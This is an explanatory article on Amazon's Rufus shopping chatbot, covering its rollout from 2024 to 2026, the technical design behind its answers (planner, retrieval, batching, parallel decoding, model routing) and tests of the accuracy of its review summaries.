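# Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping chatbot, 2024 to 2026

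## What Rufus was and how shoppers opened it

Rufus was a chatbot in Amazon's online store. From February 2024 to May 2026, shoppers in the United States could ask it questions in ordinary language, such as what to look for in a pair of headphones or whether a certain jacket could go in the washing machine. Amazon called it an "expert shopping assistant" at launch. The company first built it into its existing shopping app and later added it to the website. In May 2026, Amazon merged Rufus with Alexa+, a version of its Alexa voice assistant rebuilt around generative AI (AI that produces new text or images), and called the result Alexa for Shopping.

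A chatbot is a program that people converse with, usually in writing. Rufus composed its replies with a large language model (LLM), whereas older chatbots mostly picked theirs from scripts. An LLM learns from very large amounts of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes an answer one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. According to Amazon, the training material for Rufus included the company's product catalog, customer reviews, customers' posted questions and answers about products, and information from across the web. Rufus also drew on relevant text from these sources when it wrote an answer.

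Amazon's store already had a search engine, which lists products that match the shopper's words. That works well for someone who knows what to type, but less well for someone who wants to know how trail running shoes differ from road running shoes. Rufus could explain the difference and then suggest shoes.

### One exchange from the beta

Amazon first released Rufus as a beta, or trial version, to a limited group of customers. Soon after the announcement, a reporter for the technology news site GeekWire tried it while shopping for a trainer, a stand that turns a road bike into a stationary one. The reporter knew the bike's make and model but not its wheel size, so could not tell which trainers would fit.

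The reporter opened Rufus in the Amazon app and asked it to recommend a trainer for a Raleigh Cadent 2. Rufus replied that the Cadent 2 was a hybrid bike for roads and light off-road riding. It recommended a "wheel-on" trainer that would fit 700c wheels (a standard size) and quick-release axles, and suggested several products. A Google search confirmed the wheel size. With an ordinary search for "bike trainer", the reporter would have had to find the wheel size elsewhere and compare it with each listing.

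Each suggested product was a link that generally led to search results for the product's name rather than directly to its product page.

Later in the same chat, the reporter asked whether a different group of trainers would also fit. Rufus replied that it did not have enough information about the bike. The reporter repeated the make and model, which Rufus had used to answer earlier, but it still asked for the bike's specifications. One session cannot show how often this happened. Amazon had warned in its announcement that the technology "won't always get it exactly right", and it asked customers to rate each answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down and add optional comments.

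### What Amazon said it was for

The launch announcement named five uses, each with sample questions:

- Learning about a category of product. A shopper could ask "what to consider when buying headphones?" and get general advice before looking at any particular pair.
- Shopping for an occasion or purpose. For "what do I need for cold weather golf?", Rufus would suggest kinds of product, such as base layers, jackets and gloves, along with related questions that the shopper could tap.
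- Comparing categories. Amazon's example was "what's the difference between lip gloss and lip oil?"
- Finding recommendations. A request for the "best dinosaur toys for a 5-year-old" would bring up results that the shopper could browse and narrow down.
- Asking about one product. On a product page, a shopper could ask "is this jacket machine washable?", and Rufus would answer from the listing, the customer reviews and the customer questions and answers.

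Amazon listed all five uses again when it brought Rufus to the UK. Its announcements for continental Europe and Canada left out the entry about product pages, though both still included "Are these durable?" as a sample question.

People could ask about more than this. When the GeekWire reporter asked the beta when the next order would arrive, Rufus explained where to look and linked to the page of past orders. By the time Rufus was open to everyone in the US, Amazon presented order tracking as an ordinary use, giving the example "When are my dog treats arriving?" Customers could also ask when they had last bought sunscreen. Some questions were only loosely related to shopping. Amazon mentioned one about what a soufflé requires, which a customer thinking about cookware might ask. *Amazon Brings Rufus AI Shopping Assistant to All US Customers* (2024), a report from Bloomberg Law, noted that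 Rufus would also produce celebrity biographies and suggest lakes to visit in Maine.

In all of these uses, Rufus shows text or links and the shopper decides what to do next. Rufus mostly gave advice in 2024, but by late 2025 Amazon had added several agentic features, which take actions for the shopper. A customer could ask Rufus to reorder everything for last week's pumpkin pie, and it would put the items in the cart for the customer to check before paying. A customer could also tell it to order an item automatically once the price fell to a set level, or to buy an item from another retailer's website.

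### The features before it, and the dog

Amazon's store had generative AI features before Rufus. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon debuts AI-powered Rufus shopping assistant* (2024) recounts that in August 2023 the company began showing one-paragraph summaries of a product's reviews, called review highlights, with keywords for the features that customers mentioned most. Fit Review Highlights gave customers personal guidance on which size of a garment to order. Amazon had also given sellers a tool that wrote titles and descriptions for their listings. Shoppers could not reply to the output of these features, but they could ask Rufus their own questions and follow up on its answers.

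Amazon confirms that it named the shopping assistant after Rufus, a Welsh corgi who belonged to Eric Benson, one of its first software engineers, and Susan Benson, its first managing editor. The couple joined in 1996, when the company had fewer than 20 employees, and asked Jeff Bezos whether they could bring the dog to work. According to Amazon's history of its dog-friendly offices, Rufus sat in on meetings and helped to launch new parts of the website, with an employee lowering the dog's paw onto the keyboard. Rufus died in 2009. A building at the Seattle headquarters is also named after him.

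### Release dates

Amazon announced Rufus on 1 February 2024 and released it in beta that day to what it called a "small subset" of US customers who used its mobile app. According to *Amazon Introduces Generative AI Shopping Assistant Rufus* (2024), the company had quietly started tests the month before. Amazon planned to admit the rest of its US customers in waves over the following weeks, but this took a little over five months.

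Amazon released Rufus to all US customers in July 2024, although some sources give September. Bloomberg Law reported the release on Friday 12 July, citing a blog post Amazon had published that day, and PYMNTS's *Rufus, Amazon's AI Shopping Companion, Rolls Out Nationwide* cites a press release from the same day. The September date probably comes from Amazon's own website. The post announcing the release, which describes how customers were using Rufus, is dated 18 September 2024 there in a list of articles by Rajiv Mehta, the vice president in charge of search and conversational shopping.

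Most likely, the general release came in July, and Amazon revised its July post in September to mention the desktop version, after which the website displayed the newer date. In July, PYMNTS described a release only in the app, but in the current post Amazon says customers "can now also access Rufus on desktop". Amazon does revise such posts after publication. Its UK announcement has a line near the top saying that all UK customers have Rufus, although the text below still describes a beta for selected customers.

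Amazon extended Rufus to other countries from late August 2024. *Amazon's Rufus now available in India* (Shivam, 2024) reported the Indian beta on 27 August, and *Amazon launches AI-powered shopping assistant Rufus in the UK* (Landi, 2024) reported the British one on 4 September. The Canadian beta began on 29 October, according to *Amazon pilots 'Rufus' generative AI shopping assistant in Canada* (Chain Store Age, 2024).

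Germany, France, Italy and Spain received the beta together, most likely on the same day as Canada or close to it. Engadget's *Amazon's AI-powered shopping assistant Rufus launches in Europe today* places the launch after the UK's, and Digital Watch's *Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, goes global* treats Europe and the Americas as a single expansion. Amazon's European and Canadian announcements fit this timing, since both list the US, the UK and India as the countries that already had Rufus, and neither mentions the other's market. Japan also had Rufus.

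Amazon used the name Rufus in the US for a little over two years and three months. On 13 May 2026, in Amazon's words, Rufus "was renamed Alexa for Shopping". Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) described the change as a replacement, with Amazon folding Rufus into Alexa+. Amazon kept the old name for a while longer abroad. CoRRiENTE's *Amazon、AIショッピングアシスタント「Rufus」を「Alexa for Shopping」に刷新* (2026) reported that Amazon dropped it in Japan on 12 November 2026. On the same day, *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada* (Blake, 2026) reported the new assistant's arrival there, and *Alexa für Shopping* (Hesse, 2026) reported its arrival in Germany and Austria.

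### From the search bar to an icon

In the first US beta, shoppers opened Rufus by typing or speaking a question into the usual search bar at the top of the Amazon app. A chat box then appeared at the bottom of the screen. They could enlarge it to read the whole answer, tap one of Rufus's suggested questions, or ask another of their own. Swiping down returned the box to the bottom of the screen and left the usual search results in view. A GeekWire reporter could dictate a question, but Rufus answered in text.

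Customers in the beta could come across Rufus by typing a question into the search bar, even if they had never heard of it. Pillai wrote in *Entrepreneur* at the time that Rufus had no dedicated button, but GeekWire found that users could also open it by pulling up a tab from the bottom of the app.

By July 2024 Amazon had changed its instructions for opening Rufus. It told customers to update the app and then tap an icon of two chat bubbles with a sparkle, in the navigation bar at the bottom of the screen. On a computer, the icon was at the top left of the page. Amazon's post gave no reason for the change. In the UK, continental Europe and Canada, Amazon directed beta users to an icon in the bottom right corner of the app from the start.

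Shoppers could open Rufus with one tap, but first they had to know it existed and recognize its chat-bubble icon. They also had to decide, before typing anything, to ask a chatbot a question instead of searching for a product. Most people who open a shopping app go to the search bar out of habit. Someone who had never tried Rufus would not know which questions it handled well, and so had little reason to break that habit.

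The icon also had advantages. Shoppers who only wanted a list of batteries got one without having to swipe away a chat box. Those who tapped the icon had chosen to talk to a chatbot, so they were less likely to find its answers intrusive. That choice also makes it harder to compare customers who used Rufus with those who didn't, because the two groups differed from the start.

Amazon later put Rufus in more places. By late 2025 it appeared on the home page, on product pages and in Lens Live, a feature for finding products with the phone's camera. It had its own chat bar for typed questions but remained separate from the main search. A University of Illinois guide, *What Is Rufus?*, directed readers to a Rufus button at the top left of Amazon's home page, which opened a chat. When the Rufus name disappeared in the US, Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI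 Push* (2026) reported that users had needed to click a blue and orange icon to open Rufus, while its replacement would appear in the search bar by default.

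## How Rufus produced an answer

When a shopper asked Rufus "what do I need for cold-weather golf?", a small language model called the query planner classified the question and chose what information to fetch. Search tools and store databases supplied that information. A larger model then wrote the answer, which appeared on the screen as it was being written, and other systems filled in the products. Amazon described this design for 2024. In 2025 the company began to divide the work among several models.

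Nearly everything known about these parts comes from Amazon's own engineers. They published several accounts through Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, which sells the same chips and services to outside customers. The accounts cover speed and cost, which interest those customers, in much more detail than the accuracy of Rufus's answers.

### Planning what to look up

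The planner had to work out what the shopper wanted, whether the shopper had typed a few keywords or a whole sentence. According to Amazon's *How Rufus doubled their inference speed and handled Prime Day traffic*, the planner classified each query and helped the system retrieve better material. This was useful for queries like the golf question. A golfer who asks it probably wants to know which kinds of clothing to buy, and a search for products matching the words "cold", "weather" and "golf" answers that only indirectly.

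Amazon has not published Rufus's plan for this question or any other, but it has published research on a very similar planner. *REAPER* (Joshi, Sarwar and colleagues, 2024), whose six authors all worked at Amazon, describes a planner for a shopping assistant that handled product questions, searches, review summaries, deliveries and customer support. The paper does not name the assistant, so its results may not hold for Rufus, but its examples show what this kind of planner does.

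Each plan listed which tools to call, in what order and with what input. A tool is a program that does one job, such as searching the catalog. The plan for "show me some options for nut free chocolate coins" had one step, a product search for those coins. "What time will my sheet pan arrive tomorrow?" needed two steps. A date tool first turned "tomorrow" into a range of dates, and a shipment tool then looked for a sheet pan due within that range. In the same format, the golf question might become one product search for cold-weather golf clothing.

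A single word could change the plan. Joshi and colleagues compare "How much memory is on a Galaxy phone" with the same question about "my Galaxy phone". A large model can answer the first from its training, but for the second, the system must find out which phone the customer bought. The page the shopper was viewing could also change the plan. "What is your favorite color" is small talk when someone has just opened the app, but on the page of a T-shirt that comes in several colors, the reviews may help answer it.

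Amazon's small planner wrote the whole plan in 207 milliseconds. The company's researchers also tried Claude 3 Sonnet, a large general model from Anthropic, for the same job. It worked one step at a time, with each lookup based on the result of the previous one, and each step took about two seconds.

They also compared the planner with a simpler classifier, which sorted questions into six fixed classes. The classifier was fast, but adding a class would have required tens of thousands of example questions. The classifier was trained on 150,000 shopping queries and the planner on about 6,000. On 600 test questions, the planner picked the right tools in the right order 96% of the time, compared with 94% for the classifier. It filled in the tools' inputs correctly 92% of the time, compared with 88% for the classifier.

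The planner started out as Mistral 7B, a freely available model with about seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Before further training, it selected the right tools only 72% of the time and sometimes added steps that belonged to the answering model. For a question about whether a tire's tread depth was between two values, it added a comparison step after the step that looked up the depth.

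Training the model on shopping plans alone made it memorize its tools so firmly that, in 77% of test cases, it called tools that were missing from its instructions. The researchers fixed this by mixing in about six times as many general exercises in following instructions.

At 96% accuracy, about one question in 25 still got the wrong tools. The researchers had also balanced their test set so that each type of question appeared about equally often, unlike the questions real shoppers would ask. They did not evaluate the final answers because they reasoned that better evidence should lead to better answers. That is plausible, but a shopper would have had no easy way to notice when a fluent answer was based on the wrong evidence.

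### Fetching the evidence

Once the plan was ready, the system fetched the material and passed it to the answering model with the question. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model writes from documents that a search has just found as well as from its training. Amazon's store changes constantly, so without retrieval Rufus would have had no information about products added after the model's training ended, such as a glove that had gone on sale the week before.

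Rufus drew mainly on the same catalog, reviews and customer questions and answers that had been used to train its model, according to Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus*. It also requested data from other store services, and Amazon mentions results from its ordinary product search. Which source was most useful depended on the question. For example, a listing should state what a golf jacket is made of, but reviews are a better place to learn whether it restricts a golfer's swing.

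These sources are less reliable than the Amazon Science article claims. Sellers write many of the listings and have an interest in making their products look good, while a review records one customer's experience. A model could summarize both faithfully and still mislead the shopper. Retrieval made Rufus less likely to invent facts, but it did not correct false claims in listings.

### Why Amazon trained its own model

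In 2024, Amazon's own model wrote the answers. Its team first considered existing models, but most did badly on the company's tests of shopping questions, Amazon wrote in November 2025. Others were larger, which made them slower and more expensive to run. The team wanted good answers about products, quickly and at a low cost per answer, and didn't need a model that could also write poetry or solve physics problems.

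Amazon trained the Rufus model mainly on shopping data from the start, whereas developers usually train a language model on general text first and adapt it to a particular field afterward. Amazon also used public information from the web, and its researchers controlled how much each source contributed.

A golfer playing in winter wants warmth without bulk, because a thick coat gets in the way of the swing. Thousands of customers have made remarks like this about jackets and base layers, but the knowledge rarely appears in one place. A model trained on them could suggest several thin layers without having to find a document with exactly that advice.

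The reasons Amazon gives for its choice are sensible, but outsiders cannot check them because the company did not name the models it rejected or publish its shopping tests. It explained the rejections only after it had begun using other companies' models, in a post that promoted the AWS service supplying those models.

### Streaming and hydration

A complete answer could take several seconds to write, so Rufus sent each token to the shopper's screen as soon as the model produced it, a method called streaming. According to Amazon, shoppers could start reading in less than a second. Streaming did not make the model finish sooner, but the golfer could read about base layers while the model was still writing about gloves.

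*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), a study that used simulated customers to evaluate shopping assistants, describes three things that Rufus could include in an answer: written replies, cards recommending products, and suggestions for related questions. Amazon had trained the model to mix its text with markup, which is a set of instructions for displaying each part of the answer.

Other systems then replaced these instructions with information from the store, a step Amazon calls hydration. The consultancy Dejan, in its outline of how Rufus worked, gives current prices and product cards as examples. In the golf answer, the model might write a sentence about windproof jackets followed by an instruction to show some, and the store's systems would supply the names, pictures and prices.

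This division of labor suits a shop because prices change often. A language model that writes a price from memory can easily get it wrong, whereas a database returns the current one. But hydration could not correct errors in the sentences around the card. If the model wrongly described a jacket as waterproof, the correct price underneath would have made the answer look more trustworthy.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

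Amazon used shoppers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If many golfers disliked answers that covered only gloves, for example, training could push the model toward answers that covered the whole outfit.

Amazon has not explained how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into scores. Developers often use ratings to train a separate model that predicts what people will like, because most answers produced during training have not been rated. Amazon may have done the same. In ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's AI shopping assistant Rufus is often wrong*, a spokesperson said that the models were "continuously learning and improving" and called customer feedback the best way to improve them. This probably refers to repeated rounds of training rather than an update after every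 rating.

Ratings are a better guide to whether people like an answer than to whether it is true. The golfer can see immediately if the advice is clear and the products look suitable, but will only find out on the course whether the gloves keep out the cold, days after the chance to rate the answer. Training on ratings alone could therefore reward wrong answers that sound confident. Amazon also evaluated Rufus in other ways, but it has not published how much weight it gave each method.

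### The wait before the first word

Rufus streamed its answers, showing text as the model wrote it, but the model could not start writing until a planner had finished the whole plan. The planner was also a language model and generated its plan one token at a time. Any delay in planning therefore added directly to the time the customer waited for the answer to appear.

Amazon set the planner a limit of 300 ms for Prime Day in July 2024. The annual sale for Prime members came just days after Rufus had opened to all US customers. To keep answers quick while many people asked questions at once, the engineers used continuous batching to serve many shoppers on the same machines and parallel decoding to shorten the planner's work.

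### Continuous batching

A language model produces each token by running through all its calculations once, which is called a pass. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every pass, and this takes up much of the time. Handling several shoppers' requests in one batch saves a lot of work, because the chip reads the parameters once and produces a token for each request.

The simplest method, static batching, keeps the same group together until every answer is complete. Suppose the golfer's answer needs 200 tokens and another shopper's needs 20. The short answer is finished after 20 passes, but its place in the batch stays empty for the other 180. Someone who asks a question in the meantime has to wait until the golfer's answer is finished.

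With continuous batching, the software checks for free places after every token. The new shopper can take the empty place after pass 20 instead of waiting until pass 200. The software also gives priority to reading new requests, which it does before generating the first token. Amazon reports that this kept the wait for a first token manageable even as the number of simultaneous requests grew. Under static batching, the wait rose in proportion to the size of the batch.

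The differing lengths of answers caused a similar problem between machines. If each machine received the same number of new questions, some would be busy with long answers while others sat idle. Amazon instead sent each question to the machine with the fewest unfinished requests. By Amazon's own measurements, this raised the system's capacity to five times an earlier baseline.

### Parallel decoding

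Batching let more people share a machine, but each plan still needed one pass per token. vLLM (2026), the project behind the open-source software Amazon used to run its models, gives the example that four tokens require four passes because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Speculative decoding avoids this limit by guessing several tokens ahead and having the model check the guesses together.

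Checking guessed tokens is quicker than writing new ones because the guesses are already there, so the model can check them all in one pass. In normal writing, it cannot begin the fifth token until it has chosen the fourth. The extra calculations add little time if the chip would otherwise be waiting for data from memory.

Many versions of speculative decoding use a second, smaller model to make the guesses. Amazon used a version it calls parallel decoding, which adds several small prediction layers, or heads, to the planner itself. AWS offers the same approach to its customers under the name Medusa. It works as follows:

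1. The planner reads the question and whatever it has written of the plan so far. Its normal output gives the next token.
2. In the same pass, the extra heads guess the tokens after that one. Each head is responsible for one position and offers several options for it.
3. The software arranges the options into a tree, in which every path from the root is a possible continuation. Amazon shows a tree four levels deep, with one level for each of four heads.
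4. The planner checks the paths together in a single pass. The software keeps the longest run of guesses that passes the check and throws away the rest.
5. The process starts again from the last accepted token.

Suppose the planner is writing a search for "cold weather golf gloves" and has reached "cold". Its normal output gives "weather". One head guesses "golf" or "hiking" as the next word, and another guesses "gloves" or "jacket" as the word after that. If "golf" passes the check but neither guess for the following word does, the planner keeps "golf" and continues from there. A wrong guess wastes some calculation but does not end up in the plan.

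The saving depends on how many tokens the planner can accept per pass. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for a plan of 24 tokens, assuming that every pass takes 10 ms.

| Tokens accepted per pass | Passes needed | Time for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary decoding) | 24 | 240 ms |
| 2 | 12 | 120 ms |
| 3 | 8 | 80 ms |

At 10 ms per pass, ordinary decoding could produce a plan of at most 30 tokens within Amazon's 300 ms limit. With two tokens accepted per pass, the limit would rise to 60. The speedup would be slightly less than double, because a pass that also checks guesses takes longer. If each pass took 11 ms, a 24-token plan would take 132 ms instead of 240 ms, about 1.8 times as fast.

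Plans are well suited to this technique because they follow a fixed format and often repeat words from the question. Their next few tokens should therefore be easier to guess than those of a free-flowing answer.

### What Amazon reported for Prime Day 2024

AWS says parallel decoding and its own chips made responses twice as fast and halved the cost of inference (running a trained model to produce output). The speed gain is believable because Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, measured 94% to 122% more tokens per second after adding Medusa heads to an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. Baseten sells this kind of service, so it also had a reason to report good results.

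The doubling in speed applied only to the planner, though, so the golfer would have noticed a smaller change. If the first words took 700 ms to appear and planning accounted for 200 ms of that, a planner twice as fast would cut the wait by one-seventh, to 600 ms. Amazon is also inconsistent about the comparison, saying in one passage that the planner is twice as fast as it was with ordinary decoding and in another that Amazon's chips are twice as fast as "traditional processors".

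On Prime Day 2024, Rufus ran on more than 80,000 chips, according to AWS. The chips were of two types that Amazon had designed for AI work, Inferentia and Trainium, and were spread over three regions of its cloud. When demand shifted, engineers could change each region's share of the traffic in less than 15 minutes. For at least 99% of requests, the first part of the response arrived within a second.

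Amazon said its costs were 4.5 times lower than those of the other systems it had evaluated, with 54% more performance per watt. AWS (2026) later identified the more expensive systems as ones based on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI companies use. Amazon did not say which GPUs it had tested or what prices it had assumed. Because Amazon makes its own chips and sells access to them, the comparison is weak evidence without those details.

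Rufus handled an average of 3 million tokens a minute, or fewer than 40 per chip. Some of the chips' capacity must have been spare, since Amazon had to prepare for the busiest moments. Amazon's post on parallel decoding also mentions "millions of queries per minute". At 3 million tokens a minute, that would leave one or two tokens for each query, far too few for an answer. The query figure may describe a brief peak or requests to the planner, but Amazon does not explain the difference.

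### A larger model on several machines

By Prime Day 2025, Amazon had replaced the answering model with a much larger one. Amazon wrote that no single machine had enough memory to hold it. Its engineers split the model across several machines, or nodes, which had to work together on every answer.

One machine, the leader, received the questions, grouped them into batches and sent the input to the other machines, called followers. The leader and followers then ran their shares of the calculations at the same time. While the model processed the input, the machines split up the text, so one might process the first half of the golfer's question and evidence while another processed the second half. Once the model began generating answers, each machine handled the answers for different shoppers.

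The machines had to exchange results constantly, and a slow connection would have canceled out much of the benefit. Amazon therefore grouped machines that were close together in its network. The design also meant that one broken machine could stop a whole group. Another program continually checked every machine, directed questions away from faulty groups and started repairs. It also reported how busy each group was, so that new questions could go to groups with room.

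Amazon wrote that the larger model made new shopping features possible and "significantly improved user engagement". It gave no figures for either model, so it is unclear how much better the answers became or whether the improvement justified the extra infrastructure.

The number of chips that ran Rufus during Prime Day 2025 is uncertain. AWS (2025) reported more than 87,000, but the company's 2026 slides give more than 120,000. Those slides also repeat, unchanged, the 2024 figures for tokens per minute, cost and performance per watt, so they may combine numbers from different dates. The figure of 87,000 is probably safer because it comes from a report written soon after the sale.

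### From one model to several

In November 2025 Amazon announced that Rufus no longer relied only on its custom model. A router now directed each question to a suitable model, choosing among the custom model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Amazon Nova, Amazon's family of general-purpose models. Rufus accessed them through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers developers models from many companies.

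Amazon used Bedrock mainly because other developers were releasing better models in the weeks or months it took to train a new version of its own. It also wanted Rufus to handle longer inputs and problems that needed several steps of reasoning. With Bedrock, the team could try a new model without major changes to the rest of the system. AWS ran the servers, which made it easier to introduce Rufus in more countries.

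The router let Amazon spend less on simple questions. A small, fast model could answer "what is the wattage on this drill?" from the listing. Planning a camping trip or choosing a gift for someone's mother called for more reasoning, and perhaps a web search. The golf question falls in between. A short list of clothing would be easy to produce, but adding a budget, a destination and a dislike of wool would make the question harder. Amazon has not published which questions went to each model, or how many.

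Shopifreaks' *Amazon struggles to replace rival AI with in-house Nova models* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, gives a less flattering reason for the use of Claude. It reports that Amazon's engineers had found Nova weaker than competing models, and that employees relied on Anthropic for demanding products, including Rufus. The item is brief and secondhand, but it is compatible with Amazon's account, since a company satisfied with its own models would have had less reason to pay for someone else's. The custom model also remained in use. A speaker at an AWS conference in December 2025 described it working alongside Nova and Claude Sonnet, according to Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatically generated transcript.

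Planning also changed. In some cases the system could predict what information a model would need and include it from the beginning. For a question about past purchases, it could include the customer's order history, which saved a step and left less room for error. In other cases the model could get more information by calling a tool. Amazon let models call several tools at once so that a slow search did not delay the others. It also used prompt caching, which stores the results of processing text that many requests share, such as the standing instructions. The speaker in December said Amazon generated some of the suggested questions on product pages before anyone requested them.

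Amazon claimed that Bedrock had increased its "development velocity" more than sixfold, but did not define the term. It could mean that the team released six times as many features, or that it needed one-sixth of the time to test a new model. A large gain is plausible because connecting to a finished model is faster than training one, but the figure came from a post written partly by AWS staff to show other companies the benefits of Bedrock.

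The new system also drew more on the web. A feature called web grounding let a Nova model look up current pages and cite them in its answer. Amazon wrote that this greatly reduced "answer defects" but gave no rate from before or after. It named *The New York Times*, *USA Today*, *Good Housekeeping* and *Vogue* among Rufus's sources for questions about products and trends. The golfer could now get advice based on a magazine's product tests as well as the opinions of Amazon's customers.

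Amazon used another language model as a judge to check the answers. A judge model receives a question and an answer, often with instructions on what counts as correct, and grades the answer. It can grade far more conversations than human reviewers could. But it can miss errors that it would have made itself, so developers usually compare a sample of its grades with human ones. Amazon did not publish the grades for Rufus or any comparison with human grades.

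The company also tracked response times, how often customers returned and how many messages they exchanged with Rufus. The number of messages is an ambiguous measure, because a long conversation may come from an interested shopper or from one who has to repeat themselves, like the GeekWire reporter who gave Rufus the same make and model of bike twice.

### What Amazon did not publish

Amazon described the 2024 model only as having "multi-billion" parameters, which could mean a few billion or several hundred billion. It ran the model across 24 processing cores on one type of machine and 32 on another, but models of many sizes could run that way. Amazon said only that the 2025 model was much larger.

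It also published no error rate for Rufus. An overall rate would have been useful, but a separate rate for each stage would have been more informative, because the same bad answer can have several causes. In the reporter's case, the planner may have failed to pass on the name of the bike from earlier in the chat, the search may have found no specifications, or the answering model may have failed to use those it was given. Each fault would need a different fix, but an outsider could not tell which had occurred.

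## Review summaries and questions on product pages

Shoppers on a product page could ask Rufus about the item by tapping a suggested question or typing their own in a bar labeled "Looking for specific info?" For example, they could ask whether a coffee maker was easy to clean or whether a tennis racket suited beginners. Rufus answered from the listing, the reviews and other customers' questions and answers.

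Shoppers could also tap "What do customers say?" for what Amazon described as a quick overview of the reviews. The product page already had a similarly named paragraph, "Customers say", directly above the reviews. It was part of review highlights, a separate feature dating from August 2023. According to AWS's *Innovating with generative AI across Amazon*, Rufus worked in real time, while review highlights summarized reviews offline, in advance.

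In a later guide to its shopping tools, Amazon mentioned asking Rufus "What do customers say?" in its entry on review highlights, so Rufus may have reused the stored summary. Amazon has not explained the connection. The tests described in this section examined the printed paragraphs or other companies' summaries, so they are only indirect evidence about Rufus.

### Suggested questions

Many people don't know what to ask a shopping chatbot. In *Question Suggestion for Conversational Shopping Assistants Using Product Metadata* (2024), Amazon researchers Vedula, Rokhlenko and Malmasi used language models to write questions for shoppers to tap. They warned that irrelevant, repetitive or unanswerable suggestions could damage customers' trust.

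The researchers took text about a product from either the catalog or a review and had a model write a question that the text answered. Because each question stayed paired with its source, an assistant could reply with something a person had written, which reduced the risk of an invented answer. The researchers used a public collection of Amazon reviews, keeping only those that many customers had marked as helpful or that came from Vine, Amazon's program for selected reviewers.

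A good question had to be relevant, useful for deciding whether to buy, answerable from the text, and fluent. It also had to sound like something a customer would ask. "Which colors are available for this jacket?" passed, but "Which colors do you prefer for this jacket?" failed because a salesperson would ask it. The questions for each product had to differ from one another.

The researchers tried two models. They gave Anthropic's Claude 2 written instructions, sometimes with examples. They trained a smaller model, FLAN-T5-XXL, on 1,800 pairs of texts and questions that a large model had drafted and the researchers had checked. OpenAI's GPT-4 then graded the questions written for 1,000 product texts.

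Fluency scores were close to perfect, and relevance scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 out of 1. Answerability scores were lower, at 0.63 to 0.72, although the source text partly answered more than half of the questions that failed. Some of these grades were debatable. One question was whether a surgical tool could be reused after sterilization. The researchers marked it unanswerable, even though the listing called the tool "autoclavable", meaning it can withstand steam sterilization.

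People also graded 75 of the examples. They agreed with GPT-4 91% of the time on fluency but only 61% on usefulness. GPT-4 gave usefulness scores of about 0.73, and two graders who each approved 73% of the questions at random would also agree about 61% of the time. The usefulness scores are therefore weak evidence that the questions would help anyone decide.

It is not known whether Amazon used this method in Rufus. The paper doesn't name Rufus, and it describes an offline trial and the benefits to customers "if deployed". Rufus showed suggested questions, and Amazon later generated some of them in advance, which would suit this method but also many others.

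### How Amazon made review highlights

Amazon generated the highlights in stages, according to HKU SPACE's copy of *Going beyond AI assistants*, an AWS blog post from May 2025. Older machine-learning software picked out the features that reviewers mentioned and classified each mention as positive or negative. A small language model then wrote the paragraph. Amazon ran this work in batches and stored the results, so shoppers did not have to wait for a model to process the reviews.

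Buttons below the paragraph covered individual features, such as a television device's picture quality. A green check mark meant most comments were positive, an orange minus sign meant most were negative, and gray meant neither side had a majority. Shoppers who tapped a button could see how many reviews mentioned the feature, how many of those were favorable, and short extracts.

Amazon used only written reviews from verified purchases and required several customers to share an opinion before a highlight could appear. This requirement kept one person's odd experience out of the summary. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) points out that the requirement also reduced the influence of unusual reviews. A review that mentioned none of the selected features had no effect on the summary, though its stars still counted toward the product's average rating.

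### An illustration: a jacket with disputed sizing

Suppose a jacket has 400 written reviews. The numbers and the summary in this table are invented.

| What reviewers wrote | Reviews | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| The jacket is warm | 150 | "Customers like the warmth." |
| It fits as expected | 60 | "Opinions on the size are mixed." |
| It is too small | 40 | (same sentence) |
| It is too large | 20 | (same sentence) |
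| It smelled when unpacked | 8 | "Some customers mention a smell." |
| The lining caused a rash | 3 | Nothing |

If the software counts both "too small" and "too large" as negative, there are 60 positive and 60 negative comments about size, so the button turns gray. The summary is accurate in that customers disagree, but it omits that 40 found the jacket too small and 20 found it too large. It also omits the reason. If most of the 40 wore the jacket over a thick sweater, a shopper who plans to do the same should order a larger size, but a shopper who will wear it over a shirt should not.

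One of the summary's three sentences is about the smell, although only 2% of the reviewers mentioned it and it may fade in a day. The summary omits the rash, which is more serious. Three people described it, but if they used different words, such as "rash", "itchy" and "hives", the software may not recognize a shared topic. Even if it does, more common topics may take up the available space. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) describes another production system for online stores, which builds each summary around a product's five most frequently mentioned aspects and so would leave out the rash.

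Rufus could recover some of this. A shopper could ask whether the jacket runs small over a sweater, and a good answer would separate the two groups of reviewers, if the system retrieved reviews from both. A shopper could also ask about skin irritation, but few would think to ask unless they suspected a problem. A suggested question might help, and Vedula and colleagues' method could write one from a single review. In their trial, an angry review of a toilet paper holder led to a question about whether removing it would damage the wall.

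Amazon also had an older tool for the sizing problem, which let customers filter reviews of certain clothes to those written for people of similar height and weight. This filter keeps information about who found the jacket small.

### Bloomberg's test and Amazon's reply

In December 2023, Bloomberg compared dozens of Amazon's review summaries with the underlying reviews. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s AI Product Reviews Seen Exaggerating Negative Feedback* (2023), which TechCentral republished, reported that some summaries gave far too much weight to a handful of complaints.

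| Product | Ratings | Complaint | Customers complaining | Share of ratings | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brass Birmingham board game | Over 500 | Ease of use | 4 | Under 1% | Yes |
| Penn tennis balls | Over 4,300 | Smell | 7 | Under 0.2% | Yes |
| Mason jars | Over 3,000 | Rusting lids | 16 | About 0.5% | Yes |
| Backpack | 21,315 | Cheap straps | Over 900 | Over 4% | No |

The comment on the board game took up about a third of its summary, while the backpack's summary omitted a complaint that was many times more common than any other. The summaries were therefore inconsistent as well as sometimes too negative. They also contained plain mistakes, such as calling an inversion table, a device people hang from to relieve back pain, a desk.

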